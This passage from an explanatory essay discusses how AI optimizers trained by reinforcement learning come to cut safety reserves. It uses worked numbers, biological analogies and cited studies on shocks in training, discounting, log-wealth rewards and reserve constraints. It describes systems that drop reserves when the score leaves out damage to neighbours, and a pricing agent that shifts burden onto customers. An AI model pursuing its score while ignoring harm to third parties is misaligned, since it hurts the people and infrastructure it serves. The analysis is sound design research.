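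Scott Alexander accepts this objection for groups that can't enforce rules. He describes an experiment in which researchers killed off groups of insects that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but they evolved to eat one another's young instead. The desert plants' dormant seeds don't need a group-level explanation, because the seeds that sprout also pass on the gene for dormancy.

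### How designed optimizers differ

Natural selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a reserve because of a danger that no ancestor has faced. Engineers can design a dam for a flood larger than any on record, and an AI system that plans ahead could prepare for unfamiliar dangers if its objective gave it a reason to. But planning could also help it find margins that natural selection would miss, including those it could use up only by first making changes that lower its score.

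Designed optimizers can also work much faster than natural selection, which needs thousands of generations to make a typical spare yeast gene much rarer. That leaves time for the gene to become useful again. An AI system that adjusts a factory's stocks every day could eliminate a reserve long before the bad year that would have justified it. Speed made a similar difference in Zhou and colleagues' model, where grids that faced one spark at a time, as the hares did, behaved much like tortoises if they mutated slowly.

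Crabs have different combinations of ion channels, so heat that stops one crab's stomach rhythm may leave another's working. Developers, however, can run identical copies of an AI system in thousands of places. These copies would all lack the same margin and could fail together under the same unfamiliar conditions. The hares had also become nearly identical, so one rare spark could kill almost all of them.

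Finally, biologists mostly study lineages that have survived. A species that lost its reserves and died out in the next disaster may have left fossils, but these rarely show how many spare genes or dormant seeds it had. When Zhou and colleagues removed the protected places from their model, either tortoises or hares soon took over by chance. Hares eventually died out after winning, but tortoises survived indefinitely, so anyone who looked much later would find only tortoises. The slack in living species may therefore make optimization look safer than it is, and a company that puts one AI system in charge of a power grid can't rely on selection among thousands of grids to remove unsafe systems.

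## What variation in training would make an AI optimizer keep slack

An AI system that runs a warehouse or a power grid can often raise its score by cutting reserves, because spare goods and standby generators cost money every day but are needed only occasionally. Whether it learns to keep them depends on what happens during training and on how its designers score the results.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a unit of reserve costs 1 per period, a shock strikes in any period with probability 1/1,000, and a shock without the reserve causes a loss of *L*. Going without the reserve then costs *L*/1,000 per period on average. A system that maximises its expected score keeps the reserve only if

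*L*/1,000 > 1,

which means that *L* must exceed 1,000. Selection keeps an occasionally useful gene under a similar condition.

Suppose a shock does 2,000 of damage, but the company that owns the system goes bankrupt after losing 500, and the score counts only the company's losses. The reserve costs 1 per period and saves society 2 on average, but it saves only 0.5 in the score, so the system cuts it. Encountering more shocks doesn't correct this, because it only makes the system's estimate of 500 per shock more accurate.

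### Shocks have to occur during training

Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. If training lasts 1,000 periods, about 37% of runs contain no shock. Those runs never reward the system for keeping the reserve, even if the score would count the full loss of 2,000 from a shock. Training for 3,000 periods lowers the share of runs without a shock to about 5%.

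Chance can also make the reserve look better than it is. If the loss from each shock were only 800, the reserve wouldn't be worth keeping, but about 26% of 1,000-period runs would include at least two shocks, which would make it look worthwhile.

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) reports a related problem in a trained ordering system, which followed the known principles of good ordering in some situations but not others. Poor decisions in rare situations had little or no effect on the reward, so training did little to correct them.

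Designers can make shocks more common in a simulator than in reality. If a shock strikes once in 100 periods, a 1,000-period run will almost certainly include one. But the system will keep the reserve whenever the loss exceeds 100, which is too cautious for the real world. Designers can correct this by dividing the loss counted for each shock by ten.

Training on many cases at once also helps, but mainly against shocks that hit them separately. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that by October 2025 was restocking every product Alibaba sells on its Tmall shopping site. One comparison in the paper used 55,000 records, each following a product for 90 days. A shock that hits each product independently once in 1,000 days would appear about 5,000 times in those records. If the records covered the same 90 days, a shock that hits all products together once in 1,000 days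 would have about a 9% chance of appearing.

### The damage has to count, and it has to last

Shocks in training lead an optimizer to keep slack only if the damage lowers its score. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, attributes the objective leaves out fall to their minimum, and the same applies to a reserve that prevents only losses the objective doesn't count. Ageing is a biological parallel. Selection does little to prevent harm that comes after reproduction, because that harm barely reduces fitness.

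Even a sensible score may count only part of the damage. Alibaba's score combines the share of days on which a product runs out with the average time stock waits before it sells, so a day that ends one unit short counts as much as a day that ends 1,000 units short. That may suit a shop, but the size of a shortage matters much more in a power grid.

For an optimizer to keep slack, damage also has to carry forward. Reinforcement learning often uses separate runs, called episodes, and the simulator resets after each one, whereas desert plants get no reset after a bad year. Suppose a warehouse earns 10 per period and pays 1 of that for a reserve. Without the reserve, a shock closes the warehouse until the episode ends. In a 90-period episode, it earns 810 with the reserve and about 861 on average without it, so the system cuts the reserve. In a 1,000-period episode, it earns 9,000 with the reserve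 and about 6,320 on average without it, so the system keeps the reserve.

Discounting can have the same effect as a short episode. Many training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor for each period of delay. If the warehouse runs indefinitely and the factor is 0.99, its discounted earnings are 900 with the reserve and about 910 without it. With a factor of 0.999, they are 9,000 with the reserve and about 5,000 without it.

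*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd or a longer, safe one. The short route earns 90 points, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. On a single trip the short route is better, with an average of about 89 points. But if the robot takes the same route every time, the safe one has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. Training that replaces a destroyed robot before the next trip would therefore teach it the wrong route.

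### Rebuilding has to take longer than the warning

A permanent reserve is wasteful if the system gets enough warning to build one when needed. Suppose ten warnings come in every 1,000 periods, each lasting five periods, and one of them precedes a real shock. A system that builds the reserve only during warnings holds it for 50 periods instead of 1,000 and gets the same protection. *E. coli*'s idle ribosomes, by contrast, are useful because food can arrive faster than the cell can make new ribosomes.

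The standard formula for a safety stock includes this delay. In the version that *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses, the reserve above expected demand is

*z*·*σ*·√(1 + *k*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of demand per period, *k* is the number of periods an order takes to arrive, and *z* rises with the cost of a shortage relative to the cost of storage. If *σ* is 20 units and a shortage costs nine times as much as storage, *z* is about 1.28. The reserve is then 26 units if orders arrive at once, 51 if they take three periods and 128 if they take 24. If a shortage costs only as much as storage, *z* is zero and so is the reserve.

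A simulator therefore has to include realistic delays. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent manages a simulated lending company for 132 months. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) explains that the company goes through three economic crises, that new funding takes one to six months to arrive, and that the run ends if cash falls below zero. An agent that waits for a crisis before raising money may go bankrupt before the money arrives.

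### Shocks have to vary in kind

If every shock in training is a late delivery, a warehouse system may learn to keep spare goods but no spare trucks. The simulated forests in the previous section likewise kept firebreaks mainly where sparks were common. Dropout doesn't add the missing kinds of shock, because it only disables parts of the network itself.

Domain randomisation, developed by robotics researchers, varies features of a simulator at random during training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, reality may look like one more variation. Later work also randomised physical properties such as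 friction.

Domain randomization has limits that matter for reserves. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that it seeks good average performance across the simulated environments, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its frequency and damage. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) says it assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the simulated ones. The method also leaves the reward function unchanged (*Active Domain Randomization*, 2019), so it can't make the system in the bankruptcy example count the other 1,500 of damage.

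Training can also vary hidden risks. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) simulates a business that can order cheap goods that arrive after four periods or expensive ones that arrive at once. In one version, supply sometimes fails. The risk of failure differs between training runs, and the system has to choose orders without observing that risk directly.

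### Why a reserve can look wrong in every training run

A system can also memorise its training shocks. Suppose it trains repeatedly on a few historical records, in which floods came in March of one year and September of another. If it can recognise each record, it earns the most by holding stock only shortly before the flood. A permanent reserve is therefore never the best choice in training, though it may be in a new year, when nobody knows the flood's date.

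*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) analyses this kind of problem using the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. After training in a few zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so looking through the windows would be better.

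The researchers model the robot's situation as an "epistemic POMDP", a decision problem in which the robot faces one of several possible worlds without knowing which. They prove that the best strategy on average can include actions that are suboptimal in every possible world. Such a strategy also generally has to adapt as new evidence arrives. To approximate it, they trained four networks on overlapping samples of 200 video game levels and penalised the networks for disagreeing. On new levels, this method beat a standard one in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. The games didn't test reserves, but the proof explains why training on a few known histories can undervalue them.

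Another older approach, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, rewards a system for varying its actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the objective as the expected sum of

reward + *α* × entropy of the action,

where entropy measures how unpredictable the action is and *α* sets how much that counts. They trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle in the way. The standard robot always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy robot used many routes and often got around it.

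Eysenbach and Levine also prove that the method guarantees a minimum level of performance under a limited range of changes to the environment. The guarantee requires a more pessimistic version of the reward, and the protection is appreciable only if *α* is fairly large. The variety of routes is more like the degeneracy in crabs' nerve circuits than a stockpile. Randomly varying the size of orders wouldn't reliably leave a warehouse with spare goods. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose randomness can fail badly when it doesn't match what the system is uncertain about.

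### Variation has to continue during later tuning

Developers often keep training a system after deploying it. If the later data come from a calm period, the system may lose reserves it learned to keep earlier. Soyer and Pfeiffer's simulated metabolisms similarly lost most of their alternative routes after moving from changing media to a constant one. Networks that had evolved in a constant medium also became more robust when they were moved to changing ones.

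*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Alibaba retrains its ordering system about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. This keeps the system up to date with demand, but a disruption drops out of the data about three months after it ends. Developers could preserve what the system learned from it by including records of past disruptions in every round of training.

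### Adding rewards or compounding them

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected sum of rewards. That suits a company with 1,000 independent warehouses, which can cover a loss at one with profits from the others. It is less suitable when each period's result multiplies what was left from the last, as with a single company's capital. Long-run growth then depends on the geometric mean of those multipliers, as in the model of desert seeds.

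Suppose that in each period a shock has a 1/1,000 chance of destroying a fraction *f* of a system's capital unless the system holds a reserve. A system that maximises expected capital should spend up to *f*/1,000 of its capital per period on the reserve, while one that maximises compounded growth should spend up to about −ln(1 − *f*)/1,000. The table compares the two limits.

| Capital lost in a shock | Most worth paying per period, expected capital | Most worth paying per period, compounded growth |
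|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 0.050% | 0.069% |
| 90% | 0.090% | 0.23% |
| 99% | 0.099% | 0.46% |
| 100% | 0.100% | Any cost short of all its capital |

The two rules lead to nearly the same choices when the possible losses are small, but to very different choices when a loss could be ruinous. In the bankruptcy example, a system that maximised compounded growth would keep the reserve, because the company could lose 500, which is everything it has. But the system would still ignore a shock that did little harm to the company and a great deal to its neighbours.

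*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) tests both rules on a betting game. The game is non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many separate runs differs from the long-run average within one run. The player stakes a fraction *F* of its wealth on a coin toss, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player who does this loses about 5% per round.

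The stake that maximises compounded growth is the value of *F* that maximises

½ ln(1 + 0.5*F*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*F*).

This is largest when *F* is 0.25, which gives growth of about 0.6% per round. The player therefore holds back three-quarters of its wealth, although the objective has no term for a reserve.

The researchers trained one system on ordinary rewards and another on changes in the logarithm of wealth. Each then played 100 games of 1,000 rounds, starting each game with a wealth of 100. The first system's median final wealth was 0.00025, and the second's was 5,645. The first system had still learned a good strategy for its own objective. When the researchers ran it a million times, its average final wealth was about 48,000, because it won enormous amounts in a few runs.

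The logarithm works here because wealth multiplies from round to round. When designers don't know how rewards accumulate, a program can try to learn a suitable transformation from data. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead maximises a weighted mixture of expected reward and long-run growth. Another approach repeats the same choice many times within one training episode, so that the results compound during training. In their 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

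### Recent agents with and without reserves

Capable AI models can include reserves in their plans when the score rewards them. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked several models to write ordering rules for a business that loses a sale whenever it runs out of stock. The rule from GPT-5.6 Sol predicts how much stock will remain just before the next order arrives, and orders

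*T* − *m* − *γ*√*v*,

subject to a maximum and never less than zero. Here *T* is a target, *m* is the predicted stock and *v* is the variance of that prediction. The program chooses *T* and *γ* by simulation, and a negative *γ* adds a buffer that grows with uncertainty.

Baek refitted the rule in 19 settings, and *γ* was negative in all of them. Including this term lowered costs by 0.447% on average. In these settings, the score counted every lost sale and the model had the exact demand distribution, so the experiment doesn't test preparation for unfamiliar shocks.

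Other agents have kept too little cash to survive. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million on average, but four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. In another business simulation, *CEO-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5's cash reached $6.58 million partway through but was $33,000 at the end of its best completed run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 went bankrupt every time.

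These bankruptcies are weak evidence for the margin-consumption thesis, because they generally lowered the agents' own scores. A more capable optimizer should avoid most of them, but not necessarily all. E-Commerce Bench ranks models by their average final assets across all runs, including bankrupt ones. A strategy that multiplied its money sixfold in four runs and lost everything in the fifth would average 4.8 times its starting money and outrank one that quadrupled its money every time.

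Agents can also learn to adapt to a shock instead of holding more stock beforehand. In *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026) simulated a used-car dealer that faced unannounced shocks to supply and demand. One system learned both how many cars to order and what to charge. The closest competing system learned prices but ordered cars by a standard rule. The table gives averages over 30 simulations of each system.

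| | Learned prices only | Learned prices and orders |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit, no shocks | $648 million | $673 million |
| Total profit, supply shocks only | $628 million | $609 million |
| Total profit, supply and demand shocks together | $609 million | $665 million |
| Lost sales per period during joint shocks | 261 | 258 |
| Lost sales per period during recovery from joint shocks | 111 | 103 |

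The system that learned both entered the joint shocks with slightly less stock than its rival but had more left at the end. It charged higher prices, which probably slowed sales while cars were scarce, and its orders then helped rebuild the stock. In a longer joint shock of 300 periods, it earned 11.8% more than its rival.

Adaptation worked here partly because no shock was fatal and the dealer could keep learning. Higher prices also shifted some of the burden to customers, whose extra spending counted as revenue. A grid operator that loses all its power in a storm can't recover by learning better prices.

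### Requiring a minimum reserve

When designers can't provide suitable shocks in training, they can add a penalty to the objective for not keeping the reserve. In the bankruptcy example, the reserve costs 1 per period and saves 0.5, so a penalty of more than 0.5 per period makes it worth keeping. Because the penalty applies in every period without the reserve, the system can learn from it without experiencing a shock.

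Designers can also set a minimum level of slack as a constraint that the system may not break, however much it would gain by doing so. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026) describes SafeOR-Gym, a set of training environments that adapts practical operations problems to this approach. The constraint has to apply in every period. If it applied only on average, a warehouse could meet it by holding twice the minimum in quiet months and nothing in dangerous ones.

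An optimizer required to keep a minimum amount of slack will usually keep only that amount, because more costs money unless the rest of the score rewards it. Someone therefore has to choose the right minimum, which is hardest for rare shocks that training leaves out. The safety stock formula doesn't solve this, because it estimates variation from past demand and can't detect a change in conditions. A language model may do better if it can use other information. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* instructs the model to override the formula when it detects lost shipments or a change in demand.

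The reserve also has to be usable. A warehouse required to hold 1,000 spare units could store the cheapest goods, even if nobody would need them in an emergency. The rule must also let the system use the reserve during a shock and give it time to rebuild the reserve afterwards, because a reserve that the system is never allowed to use provides no protection.

Designers can sometimes protect a reserve by giving it a routine use, much as tendons keep extra strength because they need to be stiff. A battery that smooths small changes in a grid's supply every hour pays for itself in ordinary operation, so an optimizer is less likely to remove it. But routine use can also leave the battery empty when a shock arrives, so the grid may still need a rule about how much charge to keep.
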